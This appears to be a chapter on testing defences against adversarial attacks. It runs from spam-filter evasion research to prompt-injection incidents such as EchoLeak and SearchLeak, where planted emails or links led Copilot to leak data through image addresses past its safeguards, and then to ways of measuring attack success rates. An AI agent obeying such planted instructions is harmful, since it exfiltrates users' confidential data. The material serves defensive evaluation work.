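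Filters can respond with normalisation, which means converting different spellings of a word to one standard form before counting words. The software might change "1" to "i" and close the gaps between single letters. Retraining also helps, because legitimate mail hardly ever contains "V1agra". Once people have labelled a few messages containing that spelling as spam, it becomes a stronger sign of spam than the correct spelling.

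A spam filter is a detector, but normalising text is a form of sanitising. Normalisation did not end the contest between spammers and filters. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) describe spammers adopting new tricks each time filters began detecting the old ones.

Some of these tricks worked against only one filter. POPFile counted every repetition of a word, while two rival filters counted each word once per message. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) showed how a spammer could exploit the way POPFile counted repetitions to get messages delivered. A test on either rival would probably have missed this weakness.

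### Adding innocent words

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how many innocent words a spammer needs to get a message past a filter. Lowd and Meek trained two filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up a weight for each word, but maximum entropy chooses the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The test set contained 10,000 later messages to different users. Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure that they attribute partly to users' labelling mistakes.

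Researchers first simulated spammers who got no feedback from the filter. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many real spammers had padded their messages this way that the filters had learned to associate random words with spam. Adding words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better.

Next, they simulated a spammer who could send test messages and see whether the filter blocked them. The attack had two stages:

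1. Start with a legitimate message and change it one word at a time into a spam message, until the filter first blocks it. The message is now only just on the wrong side of the threshold.
2. Add one dictionary word to this message and test it. If the filter lets it through, the word is a good one. Repeat with other words.

A longer version also ranked the good words by comparing them with words that raised the score. The table shows how many words the spammer had to add to get half of the blocked spam through, and how many test messages the spammer needed to find those words.

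| Attack | Naive Bayes, words | Naive Bayes, test messages | Maximum entropy, words | Maximum entropy, test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, best word list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best good words found | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The first row makes the attack look slightly easier than it would be for a real spammer, who would not know which list to use. An attack using the list from Reuters news articles needed only 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy.

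Before the attacks, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But attackers with feedback could beat it much more easily, because it gave some words very large weights. A company that chose between the two on a fixed test would have picked the one more vulnerable to a spammer who could experiment.

Lowd and Meek also considered whether such an attack would be worth the effort. Sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if the resulting word list gets ten million emails delivered, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

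They found that only frequent retraining was an effective defence. Adding up to 100 good words to each spam message cut the amount of spam that the filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. They then retrained the filters on 5,000 messages, including spam altered in this way, and tested them on 5,000 others. The filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attack.

The simulated spammer did not look for new words after the retraining, so the retrained filter was tested only against a fixed attack. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that owners can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find new words.

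Retraining a filter on an attacker's messages can also make it mark too much ordinary mail as spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests in which common words reduced a filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that are spam. Precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other.

### Filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues tried to build a filter that anticipates the spammer's next move. They modelled filtering as a game in which each side has gains and losses. In their simplest version, the spammer gains 20 points for each message delivered and loses one point for each word he adds. He therefore adds the fewest words that will get the message through, and gives up if he would need more than 20 words.

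Their filter knows these costs and works backwards. If x′ is the message it receives, the filter considers every original message x that the spammer would have turned into x′:

P(receiving x′ | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would send as x′

With this method, a filter can classify an innocent-looking message as spam if it is likely to be spam in disguise. Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on mail from a linguistics discussion list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481 unaltered spam messages. The table shows the results after the simulated spammer altered the spam.

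| The spammer's method | Spam missed, ordinary filter | Spam missed, anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| Adding words, at a fixed cost per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, at a cost per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The anticipating filter did well partly because the spammer did not adapt to it. He knew everything about the ordinary filter but not that its owner had replaced it. Lowd and Meek call these assumptions unrealistic, and a real spammer would presumably notice that his messages had stopped arriving.

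Dalvi and colleagues then let both sides keep adapting. In the version where the spammer adds words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The spammer added the most innocent words, which made them common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped those words, they disappeared from spam, and the filter went back to treating them as innocent. If a sanitiser's owner retrains it only on the latest attacks, old attacks may start working again in the same way, which is a good reason to keep them in the test set.

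Both studies simulated the spammers. The evidence from real use comes from the mail itself, such as the misspellings and random words in the Hotmail messages. Those senders were trying to make money and had no set time limit or list of permitted methods.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chat history. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they called EchoLeak, that let an outsider steal this information by sending an employee one email. The attack worked when the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, even if the employee had not opened the email or clicked on anything.

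*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' own account. The email got Copilot to include a picture in its answer and put confidential text in the picture's web address. When the employee's browser tried to load the picture, it sent that text to the attacker's server. Four safeguards should have prevented this or made it visible.

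| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it did not suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Injection detector | Keep malicious emails away from the model | The email seemed to address its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Link removal | Delete links to outside sites from Copilot's answers | It recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed an equivalent one |
| List of permitted sites | Stop the browser loading pictures from anywhere else | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request |
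| Naming of sources | Show which documents an answer drew on | The email asked its reader not to refer to it |

The link remover was a sanitiser, although it worked on the model's output instead of its input. Its fault is easier to repair than the detector's. A formatting language has a limited number of ways to write a link, and a programmer can cover them all by using the same rules as the software that displays the text. No one can list all the ways to word an instruction so that it seems meant for a person.

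Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) reconstructs the response from public information. Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before either company published anything. On June 11, Microsoft issued a public notice. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, and told customers they did not need to do anything, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now removes embedded pictures and the overlooked kind of link from outside content before the model reads it.

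Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against a customer, which is reassuring but hard for outsiders to check. Reddy and Gujral point out that a victim would have seen only what looked like a broken link or picture. When spam gets past a filter, the recipient can see and report it, which is how Hotmail's volunteers could label it. But someone whose assistant has leaked a file may never find out, so a company can count only the attacks that someone notices.

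Published flaws are also a selective sample, because security companies publicise attacks that work. Ravia's article promotes Aim's own protective product and gives no count of the injections that Microsoft's detector had stopped. EchoLeak shows that one route through all four safeguards existed, but not how often such attacks succeed.

### Blocking the leak instead of the instruction

A month after the EchoLeak notice, Microsoft (2025) set out its general approach. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. It classes spotlighting and its injection detector as probabilistic. Since some injections will get past them, Microsoft also tries to ensure that a successful one does no harm. After an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported a leak through images in an assistant's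 answers, Microsoft blocked that method outright and looked for variants.

A year later, in June 2026, the security company Varonis described a new variant that used a flaw in Copilot's search page, which Microsoft has since fixed. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the victim had to click a link that pointed to a genuine Microsoft address and contained the attacker's instructions. Copilot then searched the victim's mail and put what it found in the address of a picture.

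Copilot had a sanitiser that turned such pictures into harmless text, but it ran only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so by then the browser had already requested the picture. Bing's image search, a Microsoft service on the list of permitted sites, passed the request to the attacker, as Teams had in EchoLeak.

The sanitiser's rule was sound, and it would have passed a test that examined only finished answers. Varonis recommends that developers clean the text when the browser displays it. A filter on incoming email would not have helped either, because the instructions did not arrive in the text of an email.

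OpenAI makes a similarly narrow promise about the links its agents open. Its safeguards are meant to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a web address, but OpenAI says they do not guarantee that the linked page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

### Invisible characters

Simple normalisation can fully remove instructions written in invisible characters, one kind of attack on these products. Microsoft mentions that attackers may hide instructions from the user this way or in white text on a white background. A program can delete every character on a complete list of invisible characters, so the cleaned text contains none of them, whatever the attacker writes. A digits-only filter gives the same kind of guarantee for phone numbers.

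Removing the spaces from "V i a g r a" is less reliable than deleting invisible characters, because the filter has to guess which spaces the sender added to disguise the word. Invisible characters seldom carry meaning, except for the joining characters that some scripts and emoji need. A developer can keep those where they belong and delete them elsewhere, but attackers can try to exploit each exception.

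The guarantee also depends on where the deletion step runs. Deletion should come before any filter that looks for words, since an invisible character inside a word could hide the word from the filter. If a later step decodes the text, for example from base64, the program must clean it again. The program must also clean text from every route by which it reaches the model.

An attacker can still write his instruction in ordinary letters. The EchoLeak email needed no invisible characters, because its instructions looked like normal business.

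### Browsing agents and continuous repair

A browsing agent reads web pages written by many strangers, and clicks and types on the user's behalf. The companies that make these agents say the work of defending them never ends.

OpenAI released a security update for its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in December 2025, after an automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a repeated cycle of searching for attacks, training the agent to resist those that succeed and strengthening the surrounding safeguards. The company also feeds in methods it sees real attackers using. In one example, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

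OpenAI says that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A spokesperson would not say whether the update to Atlas had measurably reduced successful attacks, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. Outsiders therefore do not know how much safer the update made Atlas.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. The fake invoice and the disguised compliance notice that experts wrote in tests fit this description. This suggests that those tests were realistic, although the real-world evidence comes from one company.

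Anthropic has also published figures for an extension that lets its Claude models operate the Chrome browser. The company began with a limited trial in August 2025 because, it said, internal tests could not reproduce "the full complexity of how people browse in the real world" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. The programmer Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate".

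In November 2025, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. With improved safeguards, 1.4% of the attacks that the model encountered succeeded. That rate came from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so roughly 30 to 45 succeeded. Those successes could all have come from one environment or been spread across most of them, and the difference would matter a great deal to users.

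Anthropic later retired its original test because none of the attacks in it still worked against the newest models. It now uses stronger attacks from professional red teamers, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (August 2026). Opus 4.5 has results from before and after the change.

| Test | ASR, Opus 4.5 alone | ASR, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 |
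|---|---|---|
| Reported in November 2025 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Reported in August 2026 | 17.6% | 16.7% |

The safeguards stopped more than four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the first test, but only about a twentieth in the second. The tests also differed in other ways, so it is safer to compare figures within a row than between rows. Still, the figures suggest that the safeguards worked against the attacks of their time but gave little protection against later ones. These safeguards were detectors that warn the model about suspicious text, so the result applies to sanitisers only by analogy.

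With newer safeguards, which also check each action before the agent takes it, no attack in the current test succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5. The success rate against Fable 5 was 0.3%. Anthropic adds each newly successful attack to a library that it uses to train later models and safeguards. These attacks come from automated attackers, outside red teamers and monitoring of real use, though monitoring adds only the attacks it detects. Anthropic does not say whether it keeps the test attacks out of the library, so the low rates may partly reflect training on those attacks.

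Anthropic and OpenAI have disagreed about whether humans or automated systems find the best attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. A month later, OpenAI said its automated attacker had found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports.

Anthropic's help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports an attack success rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 in an internal test that combines known effective techniques. It also warns that the company's tests may not cover new attacks, and strongly advises against using the extension to manage bank accounts or medical information.

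## How to run such a test and read its numbers

The 0.08% on Anthropic's help page could come from a very secure product or from a test with many weak attempts. To tell which, a reader needs to know what the testers counted, how many attempts they made and what resources the attackers had.

### Three quantities called ASR

Suppose four people attack a sanitiser on ten test cases. Each makes 25 attempts per case, and 20 of the 1,000 total attempts succeed. The first person breaks five cases, the second breaks two of those five, the third breaks one that nobody else breaks, and the fourth breaks none.

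| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of submissions that succeed | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
| Share of test cases broken by anyone | 6 / 10 | 60% |
| Chance that one attacker breaks one case within 25 attempts | (5 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 40 | 20% |

Testers have called all three of these measures the attack success rate. The share of submissions that succeed depends heavily on attackers' habits, as the open competitions showed. The share of cases broken by anyone can only rise as more people join. The chance for one attacker is closest to what Anna needs to know about a stranger, but it is an average over people of very different skill. In this example, the first person's chance is 50% and the fourth's is zero.

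Real contests produce equally large gaps between measures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a public challenge in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and some 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The paper's main measure instead divides successes by user sessions, and its averages for four categories of violation range from 7.0% to 17.1%. On a chosen subset of the attacks, the success rate approached 100% within ten queries for most models.

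Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing attack success rates (ASRs) measured in different ways to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. They discuss a paper that reported an ASR of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from picking the best of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from a single response to each. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would still succeed 98% of the time.

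Some attackers get only one chance, for example because a failed email would alert the victim, so they need an attack that works reliably. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a case as broken only if every attempt succeeds. An attack that works 60% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only an 8% chance of succeeding all five times.

### Ten successes in 355 submissions

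In the expert challenge against CommandSans, the reported ASR of 2.82% probably means 10 successes in 355 submissions. A different set of 355 submissions would have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson formula, a standard method that works well for small counts, gives a range for the underlying rate. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of submissions and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is:

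[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 10 in 355, this gives a plausible range of 1.5% to 5.1%, so a rival sanitiser with an ASR of 4% in a test of the same size would not be clearly worse.

A low success rate per attempt can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The table applies this formula to the observed rate, to both ends of the range, and to the highest rate that would be plausible if no submission had succeeded.

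| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 25 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84% (upper limit after 0 in 355) | 19% | 57% |
| 1.5% | 31% | 78% |
| 2.8% (observed) | 51% | 94% |
| 5.1% | 73% | over 99% |

The 0.84% is the success rate at which 355 attempts in a row would all fail 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − p)³⁵⁵ = 0.05. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer, so testers would need about 3,000 failures and no successes to lower the limit to 0.1%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses a stricter convention for the opposite case, in which every trial succeeds. It allows 2.5% for error on each side instead of 5% on one, which would raise the limit here to 1.0%.

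These limits apply only to attempts like those the testers made, but robustness depends on the best attack that nobody tried.

### Why attempts are not independent

The ICML benchmark showed that attackers learn from failure, so their later attempts tend to be better than their earlier ones. The formula can therefore understate their chance of success over many attempts.

Differences between cases lower the share of cases that attackers break over repeated attempts. Suppose the average success rate is 2.8%, but attacks succeed 28% of the time on one case in ten and never on the other nine. After 100 attempts on each case, attackers will have broken about 10% of the cases, rather than the 94% expected if every case had a 2.8% success rate.

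Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 models and collected 49 responses to each under various settings. Making the responses more random left the average success rate for a single response at about 20%, except at the most extreme settings. But more requests succeeded at least once, because more of them had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

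CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, advises testers to try attacks several times and to look at results task by task. Repeating attacks on agents raised the attacks' average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success on every task, three attempts would have raised the rate to 92%. Some tasks were probably much harder to hijack than others, and an average doesn't show those differences.

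Attackers also reuse what works. All but one of the successful emails in the CommandSans challenge relied on broken-up words, so the ten successes represent only two discoveries. This makes the range of 1.5% to 5.1% too narrow. Statisticians adjust for such clusters by replacing n with a smaller effective number:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Here m is the number of submissions in a cluster, and r measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 355 submissions came from 20 working sessions and r was 0.2, they would carry as much information as about 80 independent ones, and the range would widen to roughly 0.8% to 9%. The session count and r are invented here, because Das and colleagues do not say who made which submission. Testers who record who made each submission can calculate the real values of m and r.

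### What attackers know, see and earn

A test meant to find a sanitiser's weaknesses should give attackers its code and prompts, for the reasons Kerckhoffs gave. Withholding them usually lowers the attack success rate (ASR), as it did with MELON, and the result then reflects both how strong the defence is and how hard it is to guess how it works.

Feedback has a similar effect. Detailed feedback, such as the CommandSans experts had, helps attackers find weaknesses quickly. A test with sparse feedback, such as Microsoft's email challenge, gives a better estimate of what an outsider could do without a copy of the system to practise on.

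The number of hours matters because some attacks take a long time to find. If testers stop after two hours, they can't distinguish a sanitiser that would have failed in the third hour from one that would have lasted a month. The simplest remedy is to record when each case first breaks and plot the share of broken cases against the number of attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, recommend such a curve because results at a single budget can mislead. In their tests on the model Vicuna, one jailbreak beat another by 64% to 32%. When they changed the number of responses and how one search was organised, it lost by 16% to 66%.

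How attackers are paid affects what they look for. A flat hourly fee gives them little reason to persist with the hardest cases, while a prize for every success encourages minor variations on an attack that already works. Paying for the first break of each case, with a bonus for each new method, would direct effort to the cases and methods that testers know least about. Organisers should also state how experienced the attackers are and report each person's results without names.

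### The undefended control and utility

If attackers fail, the sanitiser may have stopped them, or the agent may have been hard to attack even without it. Testers therefore need an undefended control, in which attackers target the same agent without the sanitiser, on the same cases and with the same budget.

Attackers should not choose which version to work on, because the better ones may prefer the harder challenge, but organisers can assign them at random. If each person attacks both versions, half should start with the defended one, because practice on one version will help them attack the other.

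Small teams can measure only large effects. Organisers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% in the share of attackers who succeed, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 60% to 20% would take roughly 20 in each. A team of seven can prove that a sanitiser fails, but it can't measure a modest improvement unless each member attacks many cases.

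The control also needs the same number of attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak, and counted a request as successful if any of 50 responses complied. The ASR was 83%, close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but repetition evidently explains much of the jailbreak's apparent effectiveness.

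Testers must measure utility and ASR on the same system, with the same model, instructions and sanitiser settings. Otherwise a developer could report the ASR of a strict setting and the utility of a lenient one. Testers should also measure utility on varied tasks. In the CommandSans challenge, the utility figure covered only one request for a summary. Nasr and colleagues attacked 80 AgentDojo cases that excluded banking but measured utility on the whole benchmark, so their two figures cover somewhat different tasks.

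### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Ordinary code can check whether an agent sent an email to the attacker's address. Judging whether an answer is harmful is harder, and testers often use a language model or a list of phrases to do it. Nguyen and colleagues scored jailbreaks translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The ASR was 96.0% when they counted every response without a stock refusal phrase, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the response was specific and convincing. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

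Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes. If a is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average:

measured ASR = t × a + f × (1 − a)

False alarms matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge correctly labels 90% of those but also labels 2% of the failed attacks as successes. The measured ASR is then 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the reported successes are false alarms.

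Repeated attempts make this worse. If the same judge's mistakes were independent, a perfect defence would appear to fail at least once in 87% of 100-attempt runs.

People should therefore check the judge. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, three people independently reviewed a sample of the judge's labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. Nasr and colleagues found that AgentDojo's automatic scoring sometimes failed in their contest, so they let competitors appeal to human judges. Attackers have no reason to appeal when a failed attack is scored as a success, so an appeals process alone will raise the ASR. Organisers should also review a sample of the successes, or all of them if there are few.

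The judge must also be separate from the defence. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe a defence that runs the test's judge internally and blocks anything the judge would classify as unsafe. Such a defence would get a perfect score and still let through every attack the judge misses.

### Testing again after a repair

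When attackers find a weakness, the developer usually changes the sanitiser and replays the successful attacks. If those attacks now fail, the repair works against them. But the attackers wrote them for the old version, so the replay is a fixed test, even if the attacks came from a good adaptive one.

The ASR of 1.69% for the hardened version of CommandSans probably came from such a replay. Even if it had come from 355 fresh and independent attempts, the range would be 0.8% to 3.6%, which overlaps the range for the first version.

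In image tests by Zhang and colleagues, the short additions that their program had learned on plain text succeeded 1.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini in AgentDojo when the researchers replayed them as images. The rate was 12.2% when the program learned on images from the start, so a developer who relied on the replay would have underestimated the risk by a factor of eleven.

Replayed attacks sometimes do better than new ones, as they did in other image tests, so it is best to run both and pool the results.

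In a new round, attackers should get the repaired version, an explanation of what changed and as much time as before. Some of the original attackers should return, because they know the system. Others should be new, because repeated repairs may have fitted the sanitiser to one team's methods. The developer should report every round, since a good result in the last one may only mean that the attackers had run out of ideas.

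### Objections to adaptive tests

Adaptive tests can be expensive. The seven experts who attacked image rendering cost about $20,000, more than many university groups could spend on one experiment. Developers can start with a less expensive test by attacking their own defence by hand. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to spend some time doing this, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses. One reliable attack is enough to disprove a claim of robustness, so a weak sanitiser may fail within an afternoon. Only defences that survive inexpensive tests need an expensive one. Stating the budget then helps readers judge how strongly the result supports the defence.

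The results of such a test are hard to reproduce. Rando and colleagues point out that companies update their models without announcing it, so a later team may be testing a different system. People who have already searched for attacks also can't search again as if for the first time. But others can check a reported success by running the same text several times on the same version of the model. A reported failure to find attacks is harder to check, and the best evidence for it is an open invitation to attack the defence. Nasr and colleagues urge developers to release their code and an easy interface so that other people can try.

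A log that lists every attempt, with its author, time, test case and outcome, would also let readers calculate all three kinds of ASR themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues wanted to recalculate published success rates on a common basis, but the logged data were not detailed enough, so they had to run new experiments.

The result also depends on whom the organisers hire. An undefended control shows whether a team can attack the agent, but not whether it can get past a sanitiser. Organisers could add a second sanitiser that other teams have already broken. If the new team cannot break it too, its failure against the new sanitiser is only weak evidence that the new sanitiser works.

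The strongest objection to adaptive tests is that they assume attackers more capable than real ones. Few strangers have the source code, a list of deleted words and 800 free attempts. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. That is reasonable for judging a claim of robustness, but a company deciding whether to buy a sanitiser may care a great deal about the difficulty. Rando and colleagues also report the view that defences which only make attacks less likely may be enough in practice.

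The company can answer its question by measuring how many queries an attacker needs to break the defence. Nasr and colleagues report the median number of queries their search needed for its first success. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13 without a defence and 46 with the PIGuard detector. Against GPT-5 Mini, it was 58 without a defence and 110 with MELON. Attacks on the defended models therefore needed roughly two to four times as many queries, which may deter someone who has to send each attempt to a real mailbox but not someone who can test attempts on a private copy of the system.

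Those medians leave out every case that was still unbroken after 800 queries, which makes strong defences look easier to break than they are. With GPT-5 Mini and spotlighting, the reported median was 73.5 queries, but the search broke only 47% of cases, so the median over all cases was more than 800. Testers should include the unbroken cases and report the median as "more than 800" when fewer than half the cases break.

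Money and working time are also useful measures, if they are recorded for the defence being tested. Zhang and colleagues hired experts who produced 386 successful texts, at about $52 and 22 minutes each. However, a text counted as successful if it worked on any of four models, as text or as an image, so these figures do not measure the money or time needed to break the image defence.

Full-knowledge tests cannot predict how many attacks will succeed in real use, because that also depends on who attacks and what they want. To cover both cases, a company can run one test that gives attackers full information and another that gives them only the feedback a real outsider would get.

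### Publishing or withholding the attacks

Publishing successful attacks lets other people confirm them, replay them on new systems and learn why they work. Nasr and colleagues argue that withholding their results would be more dangerous than publishing them, because developers would keep using defences that only appear robust. Zhang and colleagues print their attack templates and plan to release all their data, though they acknowledge that attackers could also use this material.

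Publishing the attack texts lets attackers copy them, which matters most when the target is a product that has many users and can't be fixed quickly. It also makes the texts less useful as a test, because developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a later sanitiser could then do well by recognising them.

Organisers can release only part of the material. After the Gray Swan contest, which tested 13 models, the organisers published the test environment and 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. They gave each company the attacks on its own models and sent the full collection to government institutes in Britain and the United States. The American institute, CAISI, also helped analyse the data. This arrangement lets outsiders rerun the contest but not check most of the reported successes.

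The case for publishing everything is strong when the defence is a research prototype that nobody relies on. If it is a working product, the testers should first tell the owner and allow time for a repair. They can then publish the method and a few examples, and keep the remaining attacks private for testing later versions. If no repair is possible, users still need to know about the weakness, and testers can describe it without printing a working attack.

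### What to state

An account of an adaptive test should give:

- the versions of the model and sanitiser, their settings and the dates of the test
- what the attackers knew about the defence and what they saw after each attempt
- the number of attackers, their experience, hours and pay, and the computing budget of any automated search
- the numbers of attempts, successes and test cases, with all three kinds of ASR and a range for each
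- the share of cases broken as the number of attempts grew, including those that never broke
- the same results for the undefended system
- the rule for success, who checked the judge and what happened to appeals
- utility on the same system, with a description of the tasks
- whether attackers could revise their attacks against the final version or the testers only replayed old ones
- which attacks and logs are public, and who holds the rest
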